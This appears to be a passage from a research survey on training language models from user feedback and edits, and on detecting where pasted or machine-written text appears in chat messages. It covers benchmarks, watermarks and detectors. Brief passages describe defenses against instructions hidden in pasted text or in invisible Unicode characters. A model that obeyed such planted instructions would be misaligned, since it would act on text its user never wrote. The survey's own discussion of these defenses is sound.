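Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a reason to expect such a critique to be less useful. They asked two models to improve flawed replies with and without user feedback. On complaints from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it, and the smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. The model that scored these fixes agreed only weakly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On replies with errors the team had planted, agreement was much higher, at 0.81, and feedback raised the rates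 from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen.

A model wrote the feedback on the planted errors too. Its feedback was useful because it had inserted the errors and knew where they were. The value of a follow-up seems to depend on whether it contains information that the learner lacks, and a critic model with no inside knowledge often lacks that information as well. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. A critique pasted from a model would therefore tend to miss the errors that a person is most needed to point out. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revision, not training on the feedback, but they expect the pattern to persist.

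*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found user feedback less valuable. Using the content of follow-ups helped on the short questions of MT-bench but not on the longer ones of WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame model judges for results like this. In real conversations where only the feedback-informed revision had solved the problem, their judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. Judge bias is a plausible source of error, but it alone wouldn't obviously explain why feedback helped on one test and not the other.

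### Learning from user edits

People also correct a model by editing its drafts. For example, if a deployed model drafts a 150-word email to a landlord and the user replaces nine words before sending it, 94% of the result is machine-written. A filter that discards mostly generated text would remove the whole email, including the nine replacements that show exactly where the draft failed.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from a record of the request $x$, the draft $y$ and the edited version $y'$.

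*Supervision* uses $y'$ as a target, so the learner trains on all 150 words, including the 141 it generated. It already assigned high probability to most of those 141, so training on them mainly reinforces what it already does.

*Preference learning* treats $y'$ as better than $y$ and trains the model to widen the gap between them. Misra and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises

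$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model responds, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Everything before the user's first change appears identically in both versions and cancels out. Unchanged words after that point cancel only partly, because they now follow different text. This puts much more of the update on the human contribution than supervision does.

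*Reward learning* uses only the size of the edit. Nine replacements in 150 words give a penalty of 0.06, and the model learns to write drafts that will get smaller penalties. It learns that this draft was nearly right, but not which words were wrong.

With supervised learning, the model copies any flaws left in the user's edited text, so this method suits users who keep editing until the text is what they want. Preference learning only requires that the edit improve the text, but it needs examples that cover the kinds of text the model might produce. Reward learning works best when a simple rule can predict the cost of an edit.

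Misra and colleagues compared supervision and preference learning on summaries and emails, using Llama 3.1 8B to write the drafts. A "strong" user edited for every preference on a hidden list, such as bullet points or brevity, and a "weak" user for only some of them. After training, each model wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table gives the average amount of editing that user still did, as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better:

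| Training method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

How well supervision worked depended on the editor, as the theory predicts. Training on the strong user's edits nearly halved the editing of summaries, while training on the weak user's edits had almost no effect. In one case, preference learning made summaries worse than no training did, possibly because the resulting models tended to repeat themselves. The team's trimming only partly fixed the repetition. The two combined methods were the safest choice overall, and their worst results were too close to favour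 either. Misra and colleagues analysed reward learning mathematically but didn't test it in experiments.

The users who edited were language models following preferences that researchers had written, so the experiment can't show how well the methods work on human edits. It does show that a learner picks up the preferences behind an edit even when a machine makes it. If the person with the landlord email had asked another assistant to "improve" it, the differences between the two drafts would mostly reflect that assistant's habits, and preference learning would concentrate on those differences. An untouched draft is also ambiguous. It counts as zero edits, the same as a perfect draft, but the user may not have read it.

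### Limiting how far one piece of feedback spreads

Both methods turn one user's reaction into a change that affects everybody. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to limit this with a system called SLIFT, which splits a follow-up into separate requests and checks how each relates to the original task.

SLIFT labels a request $c$ by how it relates to the task $x$. Let $V(x)$ be the set of replies that fully satisfy $x$, and $V(x;c)$ the subset that also satisfies $c$. If the two sets are the same, every valid reply already had to meet the request, and the label is *Fix*. If $V(x;c)$ is smaller but not empty, only some valid replies meet the request, and the label is *Spec*. If the request is unrelated, contradictory or too vague to act on, the label is *Null*. In one of the paper's examples, a factual correction is a Fix, a wish for a kitchen analogy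 is a Spec, and a sudden request for a poem is Null.

SLIFT then trains two small add-ons to the same frozen model, neither of which learns from Null requests. The Generalist learns only from Fix requests, through the self-distillation described above, and its behaviour becomes the default. The Specialist reads the task and the Generalist's reply, then either leaves the reply unchanged or writes guidance for one revision.

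On MemoryBench, a benchmark in which models train on simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation from whole follow-ups reached 49.6. SLIFT raised the score of the larger Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2. When Li and colleagues sent Fix and Spec requests through the Generalist together, Ministral's score dropped to 51.1, which supports keeping preferences from becoming defaults. It was just as important for the Specialist to learn when to leave a reply alone. Without examples of this, the model's IFEval score after training on real conversations fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

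SLIFT protects unevenly against machine-written feedback because it labels a request by what it asks for, not by who made it. If another assistant's critique asks for headings, the request is labelled a Spec and the damage stays local. If the critique contains a mistaken factual correction that the frozen model accepts, the correction is labelled a Fix and enters the default behaviour.

Li and colleagues also compared how usable simulated and real feedback was, counting a message as fully usable if it was relevant, specific and actionable and diagnosed the problem. Fully usable feedback appeared in 97.0% of simulated users' tasks, compared with 50.4% of real users' tasks. Matching the two sets by type of task narrowed the gap only slightly (96.7% against 54.0%). Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate how usable real people's feedback is. The gap also suggests that developers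 who keep only clear, detailed follow-ups may be selecting for the ones a model wrote.

### What a user endorses

None of these methods can rely on people agreeing with what they paste. A user might paste an answer to approve it, criticise it, have it translated or make fun of it. Philosophers of language distinguish between using words and mentioning them, and *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies the distinction to text given to AI systems. A reader of quoted text should identify its source, how far anyone is committed to its content, and whether the task is to classify, report, translate or carry out what it contains.

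Models can mistake quoted text for the writer's own view. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes classifiers that flagged posts as hateful because they quoted hate speech to object to it. Instructing the model on the difference between using words and mentioning them reduced these errors, with little loss of accuracy on real hate speech. A model that made the same mistake when learning from user messages would treat a user's criticism of pasted text as support for it.

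Even a plain reaction can be hard to interpret. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) let a small shopping agent retrain itself every night on the purchases that its simulated customers seemed to approve of, with a separate model scoring their reactions. In one version, three of five runs collapsed on the first night, when the scoring model mistook one to three polite farewells for praise, and the retrained agents mostly stopped buying anything. One customer had thanked the agent warmly for trying and left with nothing, and the scoring model gave this reaction its top score.

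Kongsilp's next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict, and learned from it only if it was. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of the farewells and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. It also recognized less of the real approval, accepting 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. For two weeks, four of its five runs did almost as well as an agent that knew the true outcomes, but they did worse over the next six weeks as approved examples remained scarce. Sarcasm is still a problem. The larger model that labelled the training reactions marked half of the sarcastic ones as approval, although it had written them.

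A user's approval is also only as reliable as the user's knowledge. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request, Kongsilp's reader interpreted their words correctly, but 80% of the examples it approved were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. A person who pastes a tax answer and writes "great, this settles it" sincerely endorses the answer, but it may still be wrong.

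### Reading the flat message from its last 45 words

In the message about the flat, a learner can use the 45 typed words to interpret the other 320. The user calls the pasted passage advice, which marks it as someone else's argument, and she criticizes its slant. She knows better than any assistant whether she wants to stay free to move. If she had written that the mortgage figures looked right, her endorsement would be much weaker evidence, since she may have no way to check them.

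OpenAI has used a similar principle for instructions. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi quotes an earlier draft under which instructions inside quoted text count only as information, unless the unquoted text explicitly overrides this. A deployed learner could treat opinions the same way, counting a pasted claim as the user's own only if the user adopts it in the typed text.

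Under that rule, the 200 pasted words are only context, not a target. The 120 polished words can count as her account of her own situation, but the learner should check them against the words she typed. If the polishing weakened her wish to stay mobile, the learner should rely on what she typed.

Her criticism is feedback, but the developer has to attach it to the right reply. Suppose she had asked the deployed learner about rental contracts earlier in the same conversation. The self-distillation method would treat her whole message as a follow-up to that answer and might penalise the answer for another assistant's bias towards buying. If her message opens the conversation, there is no earlier reply to attach the criticism to, and the method treats all 365 words as context for the learner's first reply.

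A developer could instead build a triple from inside the message, with the pasted answer as $y$ and the typed words as $o$. Kleine Buening and colleagues already train on replies that other models wrote, though they didn't try pasted ones. Training on this triple should make the words that push for buying less probable, and might make some of the answer's other words more probable. The developer would have to guess what the user had asked the other assistant, and know where the pasted text ends and the user's own words begin.

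## Recording where text came from when it is entered

*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) calls the point where pasted text ends and the user's own typing resumes the *seam*. A chat interface can observe the seam directly, because a paste inserts a block of characters at once, while typing inserts them one by one. Most interfaces discard this information and send the message as a single string, so anyone who later wants to locate the seam has to guess from the wording.

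The big advantage of a record made at entry over a guess based on wording is that it doesn't depend on style. Such guesses should get worse as models come to write more like people, while a paste is as easy to observe as ever. But each kind of record covers only one event in a text's history, and often not the one the developer cares about.

### How well models keep to an unmarked seam

There would be little need to record the boundary between pasted and typed text if models could easily find it themselves. Panthi and colleagues built a benchmark called SEAM to test something close to this ability. In each example, a user asks a model to edit a passage, pastes the passage, and types a casual comment underneath, such as "I barely slept last night". The model should return the edited passage without the comment. Panthi and colleagues use the term *absorption* for cases where the comment's meaning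 appears in the edited passage.

They took 300 passages from six public datasets, covering code, short and long prose, scientific writing and technical posts, and gave each passage to the models under six conditions:

- Clean: the user adds no comment.
- Newline: the comment begins on the line after the passage.
- Blank line: an empty line separates the two.
- Boundary: markers enclose the passage, and the comment stays outside them.
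- Mitigation: the markers come with an instruction to leave out anything outside them.
- Artifact-native: the comment follows on a new line, as in the newline condition, but suits the passage, like a code comment after code.

The scoring software looked for the comment's distinctive phrase, then for the same words in another order, then for a sentence that implied the comment. It ignored anything that also appeared in the model's clean output, and it didn't penalise a model for telling the user it had left the comment out.

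All 20 models absorbed some comments. The table gives the percentage absorbed by three frontier models and by the models with the highest and lowest rates at a bare newline:

| Model | Newline | Blank line | Boundary | Mitigation | Artifact-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3 | 32.3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 64.3 |
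| OLMo-2-32B | 66.7 | 72.3 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 25.0 |

The blank line, which is how most people would separate the two parts, didn't significantly reduce absorption in any model. Markers significantly reduced it in all 20 models except Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the instruction to the markers brought the rate to zero in ten models. But when Opus edited Python code with both, 16 of its 50 outputs were no longer valid Python, compared with none under markers alone. Half of those failures happened because Opus copied the marker lines into the code.

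Absorption also depended heavily on whether the comment fitted the passage. At a bare newline, Opus absorbed none of the casual comments that followed code but 81% of the code comments. Across the panel, 17 models absorbed significantly more when the comment suited the passage. This is worrying for the message about the flat, because the 45 typed words and the pasted argument are both ordinary prose about buying a home. If a developer used a model to split logged messages into pasted and typed parts, and it labelled those 45 words as pasted, the learner would lose the user's own view of the advice.

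SEAM tests editing, though, not training or splitting. Nobody asked the models where the pasted text ended, and a model might answer correctly even if it includes the comment in an edit. The comments also contain no requests, whereas the user with the flat ends with a question, which should make her words easier to tell apart. The rates could be too low, because Panthi and colleagues hadn't finished checking how many paraphrased comments their software missed.

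A search for real messages of this form in two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, found 20,348 likely cases. Two annotators checked a random 100; one accepted 94 and the other 93. This implies, with 95% confidence, that at least 16,557 of the likely cases are genuine. It doesn't give their rate among all messages, and neither log records which text users pasted.

### Paste marks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, now passes some of this evidence to the model. According to Panthi and colleagues, version 2.1.280, released on 22 September 2026, marks a paste in the chat box of the code editor VS Code if it has more than 800 characters or two line breaks. Anthropic's (2026) list of additions and changes for that day doesn't mention paste marking, so the date relies on Panthi and colleagues. Anthropic's guide to the VS Code extension confirms that the model receives a large paste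 marked as pasted rather than typed, in sessions where marking is on, but gives no threshold.

The terminal version works similarly. According to Anthropic's terminal guide, a paste of more than 800 characters or more than three lines shrinks to a placeholder in the input box. When the user submits the message, the model gets the full content, marked as text the user pasted from somewhere else. It also gets a warning that a paste can contain instructions the user didn't write, and that it should follow them only where the typed message asks it to. Claude Code doesn't mark pastes in sessions that don't fetch feature flags, the remote settings that switch features on.

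All of this is meant to help the model answer. A developer could keep the same marks for training, but should probably choose a different length threshold. Anthropic's 800 characters suit a placeholder meant to keep the input box usable. The VS Code rule would miss 100 of the 300 passages in SEAM, including all 50 short prose edits, where absorption was worst for several models. A log doesn't have to keep the input box tidy, so it could record every paste, however short, by storing two numbers for its start and end.

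Other products preserve the boundary between typed and pasted text by accident, or lose it. Willison (2026) notes in *Pasted File Editor* that Claude's chat app turns a large paste into a file attachment, which separates it from the typed text. On the forum of the code editor Cursor, a reply to jaden-fort in the request *Pasting into agent box collapses text* explains that Cursor collapses multi-line pastes from inside the app but not those from outside. The reverse would be better for tracing origins, since the app can already look up where its own text came from.

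A record that text was pasted doesn't show who wrote it. A developer who discards pasted text as machine-written will lose a lot of careful human writing, because people who care about a text often write it in a program with a spellchecker and then paste it in.

The absence of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, either. Claude Code's VS Code panel can suggest the user's next prompt in grey text. If the user presses Tab and sends it, a model has written the whole message, but there is no paste to record. The interface could easily record this because it made the suggestion. Dictation can cause the opposite error. Panthi and colleagues count it as traffic with no paste record, but *Disable Paste Collapse*, the documentation for an add-on to Claude Code, describes dictated paragraphs shrinking to the same placeholder as pastes. If that's right, the model receives the user's spoken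 words as text from somewhere else.

Pasted text is also hard to track when users edit it. In VS Code the pasted text stays visible in the box, so a user can paste 200 words and then rewrite 50 of them before sending. A developer would have to update the recorded positions with every keystroke, or the mark would cover words that the user typed.

Messages composed elsewhere are the hardest case. If someone writes in a notes app, pastes in a chatbot's paragraph, adds a comment and then copies everything into the input box, the interface records a single paste that doesn't show where the chatbot's text begins and ends. Messages that arrive through an API have no paste events at all.

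Software that passes along another program's output can reliably record that a machine wrote it. Since 18 September 2026, Claude Code has put a header on the results that its subagents (secondary copies of the model working on parts of a task) return to the main model, so that the results aren't mistaken for the session's own instructions. On some cloud platforms, it also labels script-written prompts so that a safety classifier doesn't attribute them to the user. When a user changes one of Claude's proposed edits in VS Code before accepting it, the model receives a note that the user changed it. That note would be valuable for learning from edits because it distinguishes drafts the user corrected from those they left alone.

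Even a record that a person started a turn does not show that the person wrote the text. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a later version, 2.1.333, that lets add-ons check whether a person started a turn. A prompt that an add-on sends when someone presses a button counts as started by a person, though the add-on may have supplied every word.

### Matching against the provider's own outputs

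A provider that keeps its model's replies can search them for text that users paste back. The simplest search looks for long runs of identical words. Two people rarely write the same 20 words in a row by chance, so a run of that length usually means copying, though both texts might be quoting the same law or poem.

Exact search fails once the user edits the text. A common remedy is to break both texts into overlapping runs of, say, five words and count how many they share. A 200-word passage contains 196 runs. Changing one word in the middle breaks five of them, so ten scattered changes still leave 146, or 74%, an obvious match. But if the user changes every fifth word, no run survives, even though four-fifths of the words are still the model's.

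Searching by meaning works better on heavily reworded text. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) stored 15 million language model outputs and searched them for the closest match to each text they checked. They identified 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs, depending on the setting, while wrongly matching 1% of human-written texts. A commercial store would be far larger, which creates more chances of a false match. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate of 18 billion messages a week, 15 million replies would accumulate in about eight minutes.

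A match also doesn't show who wrote the words first. Suppose the user with the flat asked the deployed model to polish her paragraph last week and now pastes the result back. All 120 words match a logged output, but the log also contains the draft she sent, which has most of the same words, so it would be a mistake to mark them all as machine-written. The developer can compare the draft with the output to calculate the edit magnitude instead of estimating it, and no other method here gives such a complete history of entangled text.

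The history covers only one company's model, so if a user pastes text from a rival assistant, the search finds nothing, just as it would if she had written the text herself. Providers could let each other search their logs, but each would then learn something about what the other's customers had asked.

Privacy is a problem even within one company. Replies often repeat what users confided, so a searchable store of replies would include details of people's illnesses and debts. A user who deletes a conversation presumably expects it to be deleted from that store too. Searching only the same user's earlier chats is less intrusive and would still catch a meal plan that the user pastes back in, but it would miss an answer forwarded by a friend. Storing hashes of word sequences instead of the text reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because anyone with access can hash a guessed sentence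 and check for a match.

### Watermarks in mixed text

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's choice of words. Because the pattern is in the words, it survives copying into a plain text box.

In the scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret key and the preceding token split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before each new token, and the model favours green. Someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If the green list holds a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, and $G$ of a text's $T$ tokens are green, the test score is

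$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

which is how far the count exceeds chance, in standard deviations.

Human text dilutes the watermark's pattern. If $\gamma = 0.5$, each word counts as one token, and 75% of watermarked words come out green, then the 200 pasted words about buying score about 7.1 by themselves and 5.2 as part of the 365-word message, both far beyond chance. A 40-word paste would score 3.2 by itself but 1.0 in a 365-word message, which is indistinguishable from chance. A developer who has recorded where the paste begins and ends can test it separately, which makes the watermark more useful.

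The same counts might seem to give the machine share directly. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the words carry the watermark and a fraction $p$ of those are green, the overall green rate is

$$g = (1-\varepsilon)\gamma + \varepsilon p$$

In the example, $g$ is about 0.637. With $p = 0.75$, solving for $\varepsilon$ gives 0.55, the correct value. But the developer usually doesn't know $p$, which depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing its words. With $p = 0.64$, the same count implies that nearly the whole message is watermarked.

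Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that under some watermarking schemes, no method can recover the proportion of watermarked text in a document, however long the document is. Recovery is possible under mild conditions when the scheme gives each token a score on a continuous scale, and their estimators then come as close to the true proportion as the scores allow.

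The scale matters, for example, when the scores of ordinary text are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and those of watermarked text cluster near 1. Very low scores then come almost entirely from ordinary text, whatever the watermarked words were. In the flat message, the 165 ordinary words would produce about 16 scores below 0.1, and the 200 watermarked words would produce about 2 if the model was choosing between two equally likely words each time. An entirely ordinary message of the same length would have about 36. Dividing 18 by 36 gives an estimate that half the message is ordinary text, slightly above the true figure of 45%. A lower cut-off would reduce that bias but leave fewer scores to count.

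Polishing is harder to measure with a watermark. When no other word fits, the model copies the user's word and the watermark cannot affect the choice, so the word looks unmarked even though the model generated it. Light polishing should therefore leave a faint watermark, concentrated in the words the model chose freely. Those may be the words a developer cares about, but 120 words is not much text for detecting the watermark.

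Text also has a watermark only if someone adds one. Google adds one, called SynthID, to text from Gemini, but many models have none, and users of open models can switch watermarking off. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. If a watermark is detected, it identifies the system that produced the words but not who supplied the ideas.

### Declarations and metadata

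A user can say where a text came from. This is the only method that can record whose ideas the text expresses and whether the user endorses them, as well as who worded it. For example, a user can write "ChatGPT drafted this, but it's what I think". The method also works wherever the text was composed.

It is hard to get people to report where their text came from, and to report it accurately. Few would fill in a form before asking about a meal plan. Those who did might not remember which sentences a model had changed, or might not know that a colleague's text came from a chatbot. If declared machine text got worse treatment, people would also have a reason not to declare it. A developer could ask occasionally, on a small sample of messages, and use the answers to check the other methods.

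A declaration of where text came from can also be stored in a file's metadata. The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media, publishes a list of source labels that distinguishes media created with generative AI from media edited with it. The label covers the whole file, so it doesn't show which paragraphs a model edited or how heavily.

Programmers have a similar label for code. Claude Code can credit itself in the commits (saved sets of changes) it helps make, but since 23 September 2026 users have been able to hide all such credits with a single setting. A commit without a credit could therefore have been made by a person working alone or by someone who used Claude Code and hid the credit.

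Metadata also rarely reaches a chat box. It is stored in fields alongside the text, and copying a paragraph as plain text copies only the characters. Turning a large paste into an attachment doesn't recover the metadata, because the new file is made from those same characters.

One workaround is to encode the record in invisible Unicode characters, so that it travels with the text. The same method can hide instructions to a model, and Claude Code strips invisible characters from pasted text, so it would remove the record before the message was sent.

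### What each method would record for the message about the flat

Suppose the user pastes the other assistant's 200 words, pastes her polished paragraph separately, and types the rest. At six characters a word, the pastes have about 1,200 and 720 characters. With a threshold of 800 characters, only the longer paste gets a mark.

| Method | 200 pasted words | 120 polished words | 45 typed words |
|---|---|---|---|
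| Paste mark | Pasted, author unknown | No mark, so they look typed | Typed |
| Search of own outputs | No match | A match only if the deployed learner did the polishing | No match |
| Watermark | Detectable if the other assistant uses one and the developer can test for it | Faint at best | None |
| Declaration | She calls it "advice" but names no source | None | None |
| Metadata | Lost in copying | Lost in copying | None |

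This method works worst for the polished paragraph. Unless the deployed learner polished it, the developer would probably log it as typed and trust its wording too much. Recording every paste regardless of length would fix that error, but the developer would then log her own account of her savings and plans in the same way as the rival assistant's argument.

If she had put the message together in a notes app, the interface would record one paste of 365 words. The 45 words that only she could have written would be marked as pasted, like the rest.

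## Estimating machine involvement from the text alone

When a message reaches the developer with no useful record of its origin, a detector has to use the wording alone to estimate what a model contributed.

### What a detector can return

Detectors output a category, labelled stretches of text, or a score, and each form suits a different kind of mixing.

PAN, a series of public competitions in analysing authorship, used six categories of text in 2025. In three, a person writes the text alone, starts it and has a model continue it, or writes it and has a model polish it. In two, a model writes the text, and either a person edits it or a model disguises it as human writing. The sixth is deeply mixed text.

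Categories suit a text with a simple history, such as a cover letter that someone wrote and then had a model polish. The message about the flat would correctly count as deeply mixed, but that label isn't much help because a message with 300 typed words and 65 pasted ones could get it too.

RACE, a 2026 method that Bao and colleagues cite, sorts texts into four classes by who created them and who edited them. This is closer to what a learner needs. A human created the polished paragraph about the user's savings and a model edited it, so a developer could trust its content more than its phrasing. But the class for human text edited by a model includes both texts with one corrected comma and complete rewrites.

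Labelled stretches of text, or spans, work well when the human and machine passages can be separated. In the flat message, a perfect span detector would mark one boundary after word 200 and another after word 320. A score works better for the polished paragraph, where the two contributions are mixed together without a boundary. A single score for the whole message would be hard to interpret, since 0.6 could describe a message that is partly pasted and partly typed or one that a model moderately edited throughout. It therefore makes sense to look for spans first and then score each one.

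### How EditLens scores editing

Thai and colleagues built EditLens to estimate edit magnitude when the original draft is missing. They trained it on texts for which they did have the original:

1. They collected human writing from before language models were in wide use, including reviews, stories, educational web pages and news.
2. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts under 303 different instructions, from correcting grammar to making an essay better. The models also wrote a completely new counterpart to each human text.
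3. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its original.
4. They rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1.
5. They trained a language model to predict the rescaled distance from the edited version alone.

They tried two distances in step 3. The first is one minus the cosine similarity between the two versions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The second, which they call *soft n-grams*, cuts both versions into short overlapping phrases and counts how many phrases in the edited version have a close match in meaning in the original. If the polisher only deletes words, nearly every remaining phrase still has a match, so this measure barely changes, like MixDetect's word-level scores.

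The rescaling in step 4 determines what the scores mean. For embedding distance $s$, Thai and colleagues treated anything up to 0.03 as human, because changes that small are things like an added comma. They treated anything from 0.15 upwards as fully AI-generated, since that cut-off best separated the newly written counterparts from the most heavily edited texts. Between the two limits, the score is

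$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - 0.03}{0.15 - 0.03}$$

so a distance of 0.09 becomes 0.5. A score of 1 therefore means that the text is about as far from the draft as a new text on the same subject would be. It doesn't mean that the person contributed nothing. A polisher could rewrite the paragraph about the flat so heavily that it scored 1 and still keep every fact about the user's savings and job.

The best versions of EditLens divide the scale into four bands and predict a probability for each. The final score is the average of the bands, weighted by those probabilities.

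To check the distances, Thai and colleagues asked three people who read a lot of AI text which of two edited versions contained more AI editing. Leaving out ties, the annotators' agreement with the embedding distance was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the soft n-gram measure was 0.66. EditLens is therefore trained to predict a quantity that only roughly matches what readers would call heavy editing.

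EditLens predicts that quantity well on texts like its training data. When sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, its best version was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for the version of Pangram available then. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 90.4% in both the preprint and the version that Thai and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. F1 was 94.1% for generated text, 90.4% for human text and 86.8% for edited text, so EditLens is weakest on edited text, the class that matters most for polished messages. Pangram now uses this technology, and three of the paper's four authors work for Pangram's maker, so tests by outsiders deserve extra weight.

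On APT-Eval, a collection of human texts polished to different degrees, EditLens scores had a correlation of 0.606 with the loss of semantic similarity, against 0.491 for Pangram, the best detector with a yes-or-no output. Squaring these correlations shows that EditLens accounts for about 37% of the variation and Pangram for about 24%. EditLens scores had a higher correlation, 0.799, with the number of character edits. The correlation with semantic similarity may be lower partly because Saha and Feizi removed versions whose meaning had strayed too far when they built APT-Eval, and a narrow range of differences tends to lower a correlation. Even so, a developer should read the score mainly as an estimate of how much the wording changed, because the polisher can reverse the user's meaning by removing a "not" while hardly changing the score.

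Thai and colleagues also tested whether EditLens responds specifically to AI editing or to any editing. On average, one AI edit raised the score of a human text by 0.38 but lowered the score of an AI-generated text by only 0.05. When human experts edited AI text, the score fell in 88.9% of documents, by 0.33 on average. A measure of wording should behave this way, but a lower score doesn't mean that more of the ideas came from the user.

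### Estimating scope and intensity separately

MixDetect, which Bao and colleagues built to separate the scope of editing from its intensity, predicts for each word whether a model's editing affected it and how large the change was. It learns to predict the size of a change only from words that changed. If unchanged words counted as changes of size zero, the size prediction would partly repeat the prediction of whether a word was affected.

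The scope of the editing is much easier to estimate than its intensity. On texts from the EditLens test set, predicted and true scope had a rank correlation of 0.878, compared with 0.640 for intensity. For individual replaced words, the correlation between predicted and actual intensity was only 0.384. A developer could reasonably use MixDetect to estimate that a model changed 60% of the user's 120 polished words, but shouldn't rely on it to estimate how far the meaning of "apartment" is from that of the word she originally chose.

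Finding the edited words within one message also seems harder than MixDetect's headline result suggests. Bao and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when the edited words come at the top of the ranking. It was 0.835 when they ranked the words of all the texts together, but 0.679 when they ranked each text's words separately and averaged the results. Some of the higher pooled score probably comes from distinguishing heavily edited texts from untouched ones, which doesn't help find edited words in a single paragraph.

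On APT-Eval, the predicted overall magnitude rose from 0.085 for the mildest polishing instruction to 0.317 for the strongest. Nearly all of the increase came from scope, so models given a stronger instruction seem to change more words rather than change each word more. MixDetect's scores followed the requested degree of polishing more closely than EditLens's did, with rank correlations of 0.578 and 0.470 respectively.

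MixDetect isn't an independent check on EditLens, however, because Bao and colleagues trained it on the EditLens training data. The two detectors agreed on which version of a source text had more editing in 97.9% of cases. If the data led EditLens to classify some habit of human writers as AI editing, MixDetect probably makes the same error. MixDetect's estimate of AI editing hardly changed when people edited other people's writing, so a user's repeated revisions of her own draft shouldn't raise it much either.

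### Pangram 4 and labelled spans

Commercial detectors have moved towards labelling spans within a text. Version 3.1 of Pangram's detector, released in January, splits a text into windows and gives each window one of four labels, from human-written to AI-generated (Pangram, 2026). Version 4, released in July, labels individual tokens. According to *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), it is better at finding boundaries and at recognising AI assistance interleaved with human writing. By the company's own figures in the same report, version 4 wrongly flags 0.0041% of human texts and misses 0.3396% of AI texts.

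*Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026), a guide from a company that sells an AI writing tool, explains the method using Pangram's documentation. The detector splits the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. It estimates the probabilities that each token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and also makes estimates for the whole window. It then finds the most likely sequence of labels for the document and moves the boundaries between labels to the ends of sentences. Each labelled run must be at least about two sentences long.

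A document counts as human if at least 90% of its characters have the human label, as AI if at least 80% have the AI-generated label, and as mixed otherwise. If the flat message were labelled perfectly, roughly 55% of its characters would be AI-generated, 33% AI-assisted and 12% human. It would therefore count as mixed, but the developer could ignore that verdict and use the three labelled passages directly.

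The minimum run length is a problem for short comments, the most common kind of comment on a paste. The user's 45 typed words are probably two sentences, about the shortest run the method keeps. If she had pasted the 200 words and typed only "is this right?", the only text she wrote could take on the label of the paste.

Pangram 4 also gives each passage a continuous score, which Utomo reports as

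$$P(\text{AI-generated}) + 0.5 \times P(\text{AI-assisted})$$

A passage that is certainly AI-assisted scores 0.5, and so does a passage with a 50% chance of being entirely human and a 50% chance of being entirely generated. The score alone doesn't distinguish a confident finding that AI polished the text from near-total uncertainty about who wrote it, so a developer who wants to treat the two cases differently needs the separate probabilities for human, AI-assisted and generated text.

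### Editing is not a weaker form of generation

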